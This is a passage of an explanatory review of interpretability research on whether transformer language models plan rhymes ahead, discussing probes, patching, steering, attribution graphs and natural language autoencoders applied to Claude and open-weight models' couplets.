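# Backward planning and parallel candidate continuations in transformer text generation: what the evidence shows

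## What is claimed, and how it can be tested

Large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, write text one token at a time. A token is a word, a word fragment or a symbol such as a comma. Developers train the models mostly to predict the next token of existing text. Yet much of their output looks planned. For example, the second line of a couplet ends in a rhyme and still makes sense, and "an" appears before a noun that begins with a vowel.

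A model could produce such text in two ways. It may improvise, choosing each token only when it is due, to fit the text so far. Or it may choose a later word first and then choose the words leading up to it so that it fits. The finished line can look the same either way, so reading it isn't enough to tell which method the model used. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations neural networks perform, therefore record the numbers inside a model while it writes, change some of them and see how the text is affected.

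### How a transformer writes

Almost all of these models are transformers. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the model first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then goes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes a result from the vector and adds it back in. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

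The MLP works within one position, while attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At position *i*, a head computes $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector computed from the residual stream at position *j*. The weights $A_{ij}$, which add up to one, set how much the head takes from each position. In a model that generates text from left to right, *j* can only be *i* or an earlier position.

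After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities. A run from input to probabilities is a forward pass. A program then picks the next token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. It picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

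The model adds only the chosen token to the text, but it can also reuse what it computed at earlier positions. A head in layer 20 at the newest position can draw on what the first 19 layers computed at every earlier position. For example, if the layers at the end of a poem's first line compute that the next line should end in "-ight", that result remains available while the model writes each word of the next line, even though the text doesn't state it. Later computation can't change earlier words, so nothing the model computes at a line's last word can alter the third. If a later word shapes the words before it, some trace of it must therefore exist in the model's activity by the time the model writes them, and experimenters can look for that trace.

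### Forward planning, backward planning and parallel candidates

Researchers make three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. *Forward planning* means that a model internally represents a later word or concept and that this representation causes the model to produce it. In *backward planning*, the same representation also affects the choice of earlier words, so that the later word fits. A model has *parallel candidates* when it represents two or more possible later words or continuations at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported all three in one couplet by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model ended a line with "rabbit" after its representation of "habit" had been active as an alternative.

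Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the first two claims into a definition with two conditions. Take a model with an input of *n* tokens. It engages in latent planning, "latent" because it never writes the plan out, if it has a representation of a token or concept *t* that

1. causes the model to output *t* at some position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1, and
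2. causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*.

The requirement on *k* rules out the very next token, since every language model has to represent that one in some form.

Hanna and Ameisen's example for the second condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". When the model has processed "Texas", an "Austin" representation may already be active, and setting it to zero may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the "Austin" representation to cause the word "is", which they think is unlikely because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. The article in "an accountant" is a better test because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun, and their experiments on the Qwen-3 models start with this case.

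*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms differently. It defines forward planning as the creation of early representations that encode properties of a later "goal token", whether or not these representations have any effect. It calls planning successful only if they influence the goal token and the words in between make that token more likely. The last requirement is a useful reading of "licenses", which is otherwise hard to measure because most contexts allow many words. Neither definition requires a model to compare alternatives or revise a choice, as people usually expect of planning.

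The claim about parallel candidates is the easiest to confuse with a trivial fact, which is that every language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every step. Even the "zero-layer" transformer that Elhage and colleagues discuss does this, though it only converts the current token into a vector and that vector into scores. Its scores can reflect that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it has no machinery for anything beyond the next token. Collecting different endings from many runs of a model doesn't establish the claim either, because random sampling can produce them even if the model represents at most one ending at any moment.

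Evidence for parallel candidates has to show that the model represents at least two possible later words before it reaches the point where either would appear. It should also show that each representation can cause the model to write its word, for instance that the model writes the second word when an experimenter suppresses the first. Otherwise, the second word may be active only because it is associated with the first, as "hare" might be with "rabbit".

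*Parallel routes* are two or more computations that run side by side and contribute to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small research model with 18 layers, which completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 percent probability. One route ran from the words "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Another ran from "Michael Jordan" through features related to basketball, and it raised "basketball" and lowered "football". Suppressing the start of either route had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other route. Several sports were candidates, but only for the next token, so the example shows parallel routes but not parallel candidates for a later word.

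### Probes: decodable is not the same as used

The easiest test to run is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activity. To probe for a coming word, researchers record the residual stream **h** at some position in many texts, note which word the model later wrote, and fit a function such as softmax(**Wh** + **b**), which gives each possible word a probability. If the probe predicts the word well on new texts, the activity at that position contains information about it.

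Some papers already call it planning when a model's internal activity predicts later tokens. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) infers planning from the share of variance in future tokens that internal activity accounts for. As the context grew, that share rose to nearly 0.8 in a Llama model and close to 1.0 in a Qwen model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) measures a planning horizon by how well probes predict written reasoning up to eight tokens in advance.

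Hanna and Ameisen object with the counterexample of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably decode 8, 10 and 12 from the model's activity at "6", because those numbers follow from the current one and the rule. But the task requires no plan, since the model can work out each number when it is due. The results in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* fit this reading fairly well. Accuracy generally fell with distance, and the horizon was long only in tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where the written reasoning follows a regular pattern.

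A probe may also find information that the model never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present. For one of these networks, the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for the same architecture trained on mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors with which the networks started. With random vectors instead, accuracy in a comparable test fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. These were older networks and not transformers, but the same could happen in a transformer. For example, attention at a line break may copy the sound of the preceding word into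 the residual stream there, even if no later computation uses it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give the two findings separate names. A position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe decodes the upcoming rhyme much better there than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the activity there redirects the text toward a different rhyme. At the line break of a couplet, they found the probe signal in the largest model in each of the three families they studied, but the causal effect in only one model.

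### Patching: replacing activity

The replacement that Ma and Rui require is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing its activations at a chosen layer and position with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", the replaced activations carry the difference between the two landmarks and the model uses it. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the difference matters.

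Such a map can only show where the model represents something that differs between the prompts. Both sentences are in English and about places, so patching between them cannot show where the model represents the language or the topic. To study rhyme, the experimenter needs first lines with different rhyme sounds, and the result then holds for that contrast on prompts of that kind.

Patching activity from an intact run into a corrupted one shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching from a corrupted run into an intact one shows what is necessary to maintain it. A component can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, if a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring only A does not bring it back. A component can also be sufficient without being necessary, because if either A or B is enough, the behaviour survives when only A is corrupted.

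This makes negative results hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, but the model may equally have encoded it both there and in the location tested. Heimersheim and Nanda mention backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one study, these made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

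Hanna and Ameisen used patching to check a probe. They gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. The probe used the activity at the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. Its F1 score, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B in all layers but the first. They then replaced the activity at that token, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and the original one usually stayed. The experiment shows that a good probe score cannot replace a causal test. It does not prove that the models chose the animal late, because the earlier tokens of the prompt were unchanged and may have carried the same information.

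Joining several measurements into a chain, for example from a line break to a middle word to the rhyme, raises a further difficulty. If patching one component raises an answer's score by 0.5, it might not do so after a component upstream has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally cannot determine whether the effect would persist. If B depends on A, patching A makes the model recompute B to match, while patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither patch combines a changed A with a B that does not follow from it, so an interaction that appears only in that combination goes undetected.

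The remedy is to intervene on both. Kadu and colleagues did this for two attention heads in a well-studied part of GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size. The problem is general, but it was small in the one case they measured directly.

### Steering: adding a direction

Steering adds a vector to the activity, or strengthens or weakens parts of it, and leaves the rest in place. Maar and colleagues compute their vectors as a difference of means. To push a model from category $C_1$ to category $C_2$, say from lines that rhyme with "sick" to lines that rhyme with "pain", they use

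$$s^{(\ell,i)}_{C_1\to C_2}=m\left(\frac{1}{|P_{C_2}|}\sum_{p\in P_{C_2}}x^{(\ell)}_i(p)-\frac{1}{|P_{C_1}|}\sum_{p\in P_{C_1}}x^{(\ell)}_i(p)\right)$$

where $x^{(\ell)}_i(p)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ on prompt $p$, $P_C$ is a set of example prompts from category $C$ (85 first lines for each rhyme), and the multiplier $m$ is 1.5. What the two sets of lines have in common largely cancels out, and the difference in rhyme remains. They add the vector at a single token, such as the line break, and let the model write on.

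Steering is a good way to test for backward planning because the model writes several words after steering is applied, so the experimenter can check whether the middle of the line changes along with the ending. A changed middle is not enough evidence by itself, since strong steering can disturb those words without making them lead to the new ending. The experimenter also has to show that the new words fit the new ending better than the old ones did.

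Successful steering is also uncertain evidence of how the model works when it is not steered. Later positions can attend to the steered one, so a strong vector may supply information there that the model would normally get from elsewhere. This possibility seems to weaken Maar and colleagues' argument that a change at an early position could not predictably shift a later word unless the early position held a representation of the plan. The doubt grows with the strength of the steering, and Hanna and Ameisen raised some representations to five or seven times their usual level. Patching is less exposed to this objection because it inserts only activity that the model itself has produced.

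### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Probes, patches and steering vectors require researchers to know in advance which word or rhyme they are looking for. Transcoders can find representations that researchers had not thought to look for. They address the problem that single neurons in an MLP tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

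In discussions of planning, "superposition" can also mean that a model holds several alternatives at once. This is independent of packing many concepts into fewer dimensions. A model could pack thousands of concepts into a few hundred dimensions and represent only one ending for its sentence, or it could represent two endings in dimensions that do not overlap. Ameisen and colleagues use the word only for the packing, so their evidence for superposition is not evidence that a model represents candidates in parallel.

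A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP. It takes the MLP's input **h**, computes **z** = *f*(**W**<sub>enc</sub>**h** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>), and reconstructs the MLP's output as **W**<sub>dec</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>. Training favours accurate reconstruction with only a few nonzero entries of **z** on any one token. Each entry is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. The transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features each. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in all, in which one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. To test a feature, an experimenter changes **z** to **z**′ and adds **W**<sub>dec</sub>(**z**′ − **z**) to the real MLP's output.

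Researchers can use a transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered other features, or the output, on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add "error nodes" to account for its errors on that prompt. They also hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. The effect of one feature on another is then the source's activity times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Pruning the graph to about a tenth of its nodes reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20 percent.

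The graph describes the substitute model, which may work differently from the original. Without error nodes, the best substitute for the 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of test prompts. Error nodes make the outputs match exactly, but the two models may still compute them in different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but became less similar over the following layers.

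Holding attention fixed leaves another gap in the graph. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. This gap matters for the question of planning because attention is how the model, while writing a line, retrieves anything it computed before the line began.

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model. They estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases. Such examples can show that a mechanism exists on a particular prompt, but not how common it is. A graph that shows no planned word is weak evidence that the model improvised, since the transcoder may have no feature for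 that word.

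## Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet

Much of the debate about planning in language models goes back to a couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". With greedy decoding, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

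The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and deal with the rhyme only at the end. One path would then favour words that make sense there, another would favour words that rhyme, and the model would choose "rabbit" because the word does both.

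This makes it less likely that the researchers read a plan into the data because they hoped to find one. Selection could still bias the result, since their graphs were useful for only about a quarter of prompts, including this couplet.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers built an attribution graph by working back from the output "rabbit". Several important features turned out to be at the line break (the newline token) after "grab it,", before the second line began. The graph connects them in three steps:

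1. Features active at the token "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for two words that would fit, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. Six words later, when the model has written "starving", the word features at the newline activate features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

The full graph also contains features that promote words sharing part of the sound, such as the "ab" of "grab". Features active around a word do not always promote it. One in the late layers lowers the score of "rabbit" just before the model writes it, while raising fragments such as "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure.

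The word "carrot" in the first line probably helps "rabbit" to beat "habit", because rabbits and carrots often appear together in text. This association might even activate "rabbit" without the rhyme, but it can't explain why "habit" is also active, since habits have nothing to do with carrots. It also fits poorly with the fact that the planned-word features were active only at the newline. If "carrot" had brought up rabbits as a topic, one would expect the features to stay active over a run of neighbouring tokens, as the researchers saw other features do in many other prompts.

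The graph holds attention fixed, so it doesn't show why the model used the "rabbit" features when it did in step 3. They were available from the first word of the line, but the model wrote "rabbit" only as the seventh. Some mechanism in the model must detect that the line is about to end, perhaps from its rhythm or grammar, and the graph leaves that mechanism out.

### Changing the word at the line break

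To test the graph, the researchers changed these features in the original model. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activity, and injected others by switching them on. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", a feature they had found in another poem, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. They also suppressed the rhyme features and injected features for different rhymes, which also affected the probabilities for the last word. For some experiments, they had the model write the whole line again, 500 times in each, to estimate how often each final word came up.

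In these experiments, changes in the model's output are better evidence than changes in other features, because Lindsey and colleagues held the activity fixed at its altered values up to a chosen layer. Features in those layers therefore respond as the graph predicts even if the graph is wrong. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the output as the most important check.

Next, the researchers steered against the "rabbit" and "habit" features and toward "green" at one token after another, and measured the probability of a different last word. The steering had an effect only at the newline. This is unsurprising for the suppression, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there. The result for "green" is more informative, because the researchers could add that feature at any token, including those just before the last word, yet it changed the ending only at the newline.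 So "green" does not simply promote its own word wherever it is active.

Jacopin (2026) objects in *Planning or Improvisation?* that sweeps of this kind may find the position where a change has the most effect, which need not be the position where the model commits to a word. In the small open models that Jacopin tested, the effective position was nearly always the last token before the rhyme, where an injected feature can act on the next word directly. Direct action on the next word does not explain the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because six words separate the newline from the rhyme. But the distinction still applies, because the sweep shows where the model looks up its ending, and the model might still be able to change the ending later in the line. Jacopin also points out that the sweep covered a single poem and that the original paper gives no figure for the strength of the steering.

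For a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70 percent of cases (35 of 50 lines, if they counted each poem once for each word). These poems were about moonlight, rain, boxes of books and other subjects, so the result does not depend on a carrot in the first line. "Rabbit" did not rhyme in the new poems, but the model still usually ended the line with it. This counts against the possibility that the "rabbit" feature only sets a topic and the model then picks "rabbit" because it is the word on that topic that rhymes.

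The researchers found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model improvised or the transcoder lacked the right features. This is more relevant to how often the model plans than the 70 percent figure, because an injection supplies a target whether or not the model would have formed one. Results vary across other models. Maar and colleagues changed both the rhyme and the words before it in open models by steering at the end of the first line, but Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in the couplets of Qwen-3 models.

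One of the printed successes does not match the description. After a first line about grey clouds and falling rain, the model with "rabbit" injected wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit". Perhaps the researchers counted near-synonyms or put the example in the wrong list. Either way, it suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the word, and that the model can choose the exact word late.

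A plan that contained only the concept of a rabbit would not guarantee the rhyme, since "hare" fits the concept but doesn't rhyme with "rabbit". The original couplet needs the word itself. The model may combine a "rabbit" concept from the newline with the rhyme features, which would then help again at the last word. In that case, the model would plan part of the ending in advance and choose the rest at the last word. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning covers this, because it allows the model to represent a concept instead of a token.

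### Does the line lead up to its ending?

The evidence so far concerns the last word and so bears on forward planning. Backward planning also requires the words in between to depend on the ending. The researchers therefore computed a second graph, for "like", the fourth word of the line. It contained the same "rabbit" features at the newline, which activated a group of features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a". That group promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model continued the line differently at this point, with wording that suits "habit".

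The change makes grammatical sense. A sentence that starts with "His hunger was" needs a comparison to end in "rabbit", because hunger can't be a rabbit, but it can end in "habit" without one.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as reasoning backwards from its target. This is true only in the sense that a word planned for later in the text influences an earlier one, and the graph contains one such step, from "rabbit" to "like". The computation still runs in the usual direction. After "was", the model runs through its layers once, attention brings in information from the newline, and "like" gets the highest score. The graph does not show the model comparing several ways to reach "rabbit" or counting its remaining syllables.

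Association could explain part of the effect. An active "rabbit" feature might make words related to rabbits more likely, and "rabbit" would fit naturally in a line full of such words. This may have happened in the poem about boxes of books, where the line written with the feature injected has pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Association is a poorer explanation for "like", which has no special connection with rabbits.

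The printed lines from the 25 poems also suggest that the injected word affects the grammar of the line as well as its subject. Three of the four lines with "rabbit" injected introduce the animal with "like a", and three of the four with "green" introduce the colour with "and", as in "wet and green". Almost any noun can follow "like a", and almost any adjective can follow "and" in lines like these. But the sample is tiny, and the researchers picked it from the successes. Some of the lines are also clumsy. One poem originally described the responses of a bot named Claude as "never flawed", but with "green" injected, it said the bot "tried to be helpful and green".

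The results published so far are example lines and frequencies of final words, so readers have to judge for themselves how well the middle of a line fits its ending. An experimenter could measure the fit by taking a line that the model wrote under steering, removing the last word, and giving the rest to the unmodified model. If the steered middle leads to "habit", the unmodified model should assign "habit" a higher probability after it than after "His hunger was like a starving". If steering had only disrupted the middle, the probability would not be higher.

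Even without this test, the evidence for backward planning in this couplet is good. According to the graph, "rabbit" features at the newline should favour "like", and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model chose a different and suitable phrase. Injecting words changed whole lines, mostly in ways that fit those words. The experiments support a modest form of planning, in which the model has a target for the end of the line and that target influences the words leading up to it.

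### Was "habit" a second candidate?

Lindsey and colleagues go further, writing that the model seems to use several features to represent alternative plans, "holding all of these in parallel", and that it considers multiple alternatives. Others have repeated this claim, including a forum post, *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, which takes the experiment to show that the model fell back on "one of the other words it was considering".

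Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "habit" instead, but this doesn't prove that "habit" was already a backup candidate before the suppression.

But the model could have worked out "habit" after the "rabbit" features were suppressed. The suppression changes only the newline position, and only up to a certain layer. The later layers at the newline and all the layers at the tokens that follow compute new results, and they can still use the rhyme features and the features for the "ab" sound. Few common English words rhyme with "grab it", so without "rabbit", "habit" is the obvious choice. A model that had represented only "rabbit" at the newline would probably also have ended the line with "habit".

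Two probabilities would help to separate these explanations:

$$P(\text{habit}\mid \text{rabbit off})\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{habit}\mid \text{rabbit off},\ \text{habit off})$$

Here "off" means that the experimenter sets the word's features at the newline to zero. If the "habit" features there kept "habit" available as an alternative, the second probability should be much lower than the first. If the model recomputes "habit" from the rhyme, the two should be about equal. The value should be zero because a strongly negative one could make "habit" less likely even if the model didn't normally use these features. The position sweep suppressed both words but also added "green", so it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

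The graph also raises doubt about whether "habit" was competing with "rabbit" for the end of the line. It traces what contributed to the output "rabbit", and Lindsey and colleagues, describing the candidate words as a group, report positive links from them to the features that promote "rabbit". If the links from the "habit" features are also positive, those features made "rabbit" more likely, perhaps because the two words share most of their sound and spelling. Features for a competing word should have no effect on "rabbit" or a negative one.

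The graph also cannot show how many candidates there were. In this study, a single error node combines the errors from all layers at each position, and the error node at the newline might contain other candidate words. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

The finding meets part of the standard for parallel candidates, since the model represented two suitable words well before either was due. Direct evidence also shows that the "rabbit" features can cause the model to write that word. The evidence for "habit" is indirect, and recomputation explains it equally well. The model may also have already selected "rabbit" as its only planned word, with "habit" active as a by-product of the search for a rhyme.

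### Reading the plan in words: Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers studied the same couplet in a newer model, using a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that describes a model's activations in ordinary English. The system doesn't require a list of features or a prior guess about what to look for.

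A natural language autoencoder has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activity vector, taken from one layer at one token, and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to recover the vector. If **h** is the original vector, *z* the text and AR the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

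The reconstructor should be able to recover the vector only if the text contains much of the vector's information. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect recovery. Their systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Copies of a language model cannot do this at first because they have never had to read such a vector. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer when the reconstructor could recover the vector from its text.

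For the carrot couplet, the verbalizer's text for the newline after "grab it," repeatedly mentioned rabbits. It listed possible continuations such as "He was a hungry rabbit" and "That silly habit". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, presents this as showing that Claude Opus 4.6 plans the rhyme ahead of time.

The text alone doesn't show that. The verbalizer began as a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and can presumably write couplets too. Given a vector that encodes a carrot and a rhyme with "grab it", it might come up with "rabbit" on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the general concern that the verbalizer could infer more than the vector encodes. The first stage of training may make this more likely. It used summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage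 to predict the next words. These summaries were full of expected continuations, so a list of possible endings in the verbalizer's output may partly reflect their style.

The texts also contain errors. The text for this newline quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The researchers advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens.

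Good reconstruction does not guarantee true statements either. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes systems whose first-stage training used deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. For a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, such a system was nearly as accurate at reconstruction as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were still implausible. The result may not carry over to Claude, but it shows that the two parts can learn to exchange information in false sentences.

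So it matters that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the rhyme by intervention. They edited the text for the newline, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers took the difference, Δ. They added it at the newline only, in the layer on which they had trained the system:

$$h \rightarrow h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

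At a strength α of 0.5 or higher, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This is causal evidence that activity at the newline influences the ending in a second Claude model, but it is weaker than the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers report that the steering worked only about half the time and that some lines were incoherent, with endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". An α of 0.5 means that the added vector is half as long as the activity it changes, which is a large disturbance. The researchers also point out that the vector may simply promote the word "mouse", since the edited text contained it. And because they changed the carrots to cheese, the vector may have altered the model's representation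 of the first line, leading it to "mouse" by association with cheese.

The experiment also provides little evidence about backward planning. The example line keeps "His hunger was like a" and only changes "starving" to "ferocious", which doesn't set up "mouse" any better than "rabbit".

When the researchers put both "mouse" and "house" into the edit, the two words came out equally often across samples. One vector at one position can apparently make two candidate endings likely at once, with the choice made at later steps. But the researchers created this situation, so it doesn't follow that the unmodified model was in a similar one with "rabbit" and "habit".

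They also tried a stricter test, replacing the whole vector at the newline with the one the reconstructor produced from the edited text. On Claude Opus 4.6, this left the rhyme unchanged. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse", as long as they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The Haiku result supports the earlier finding with a method that uses neither transcoders nor attribution graphs. The researchers suggest that the test may have failed on Opus because the plan matters most in another layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too imprecise. If the plan is spread out, the newline may matter less in Opus than in Haiku.

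*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces another way of reading newer Claude models, the Jacobian lens, and applies it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, it estimates how a small change in activity at one token affects the final layer at that token and at all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

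Multiplying a vector by this matrix and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words the vector tends to make the model output, now or later.

A word can appear on such a list without being planned. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", but the model wrote neither. The lens also averages over all later positions, so it does not show when the model would write a word. For the couplet, it would be most useful in an intervention, because the method lets an experimenter swap the strengths of two words in a vector and leave the rest unchanged. Swapping "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline would be a much smaller change than injecting "green" or turning carrots into cheese. The middle of the resulting line would show whether the model can write toward "habit" as readily as toward "rabbit".

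## Rhyming couplets in open models: is the line written toward the rhyme?

Only Anthropic can examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but three teams have since studied couplets in open-weight models, which anyone can run and alter because their developers release the trained parameters.

Studies disagree on whether open models write toward a rhyme. Maar and colleagues concluded that all 23 models they tested plan for a rhyme and write toward it. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom prepare for it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave a small Gemma model the line ending in "grab it" and found only improvisation.

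### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues tested models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters from four families: Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. They tested almost all of them both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests.

The researchers chose ten rhyme families, which are sets of rhyming words such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first lines, including 20 per family used only for testing. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, or 1,000 couplets per family. Each model then wrote 1,000 more couplets for each of 20 pairs of families, while the researchers steered it from one family toward the other. They steered at either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and kept the layer and position that worked best for each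 model and pair.

One of their test lines is "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma 2 9B normally continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines part after "above", and the steered one seems to lead up to "light". The regeneration test puts a number on that impression:

1. Take a second line that the model wrote, here "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".
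2. Remove the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, which leaves "Soaring above bathed in a golden".
3. Let the model supply the next word without steering, and check whether it belongs to the intended rhyme family.

Without the first line, the model has nothing to rhyme with. If it still tends to write "light" or "night", the remaining words must be the reason. Some regenerated words will fall into the right rhyme family by chance, so the researchers estimated the chance level from how often they fell into the other families.

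Unsteered lines beat chance in all 23 models. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models better than base models. Under steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. The steered rate was much lower only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering. In the regeneration test, steered lines led to the new rhymes about as well as unsteered lines led to the original ones, so steering had changed more than the last word.

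The steered result is better evidence of planning because the first line stays the same. Without steering, a first line about a bird's wing might prompt a second line about birds, which could end in "sing" without the model having planned it. That association can't explain why the same first line leads to "light" under steering.

However, the steering vector may encode meaning as well as sound. Lines in the "-ight" family end in words such as "light", "night" and "bright", so their average may include a theme of light and darkness. A second line on that theme would often end in "light" even if the model had not planned the ending. Maar and colleagues rewrote training sets in which one word was too common, which should weaken such themes but may not remove them.

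A model could also pass the test by improvising and ending the line as soon as a rhyming word happens to fit. The words just before the ending would then suit the rhyme, although the model had not chosen them for that purpose. The researchers did see some lines in which a suitable rhyme came before the line would naturally end. Removing the last three or four words instead of one would help test for this, because a lucky stopping point could not easily explain a lean toward the rhyme that far back.

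The researchers measured how early in a line steering changes the model's predictions. In one line by Gemma 3 27B, steered from "-ee" to "-ight", the most likely next word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all". The probabilities with and without steering were still similar there, and did not differ greatly until a comma later in the line. This shows that a rhyme can affect a line early, but not that the early changes make the rhyme easier to reach.

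### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

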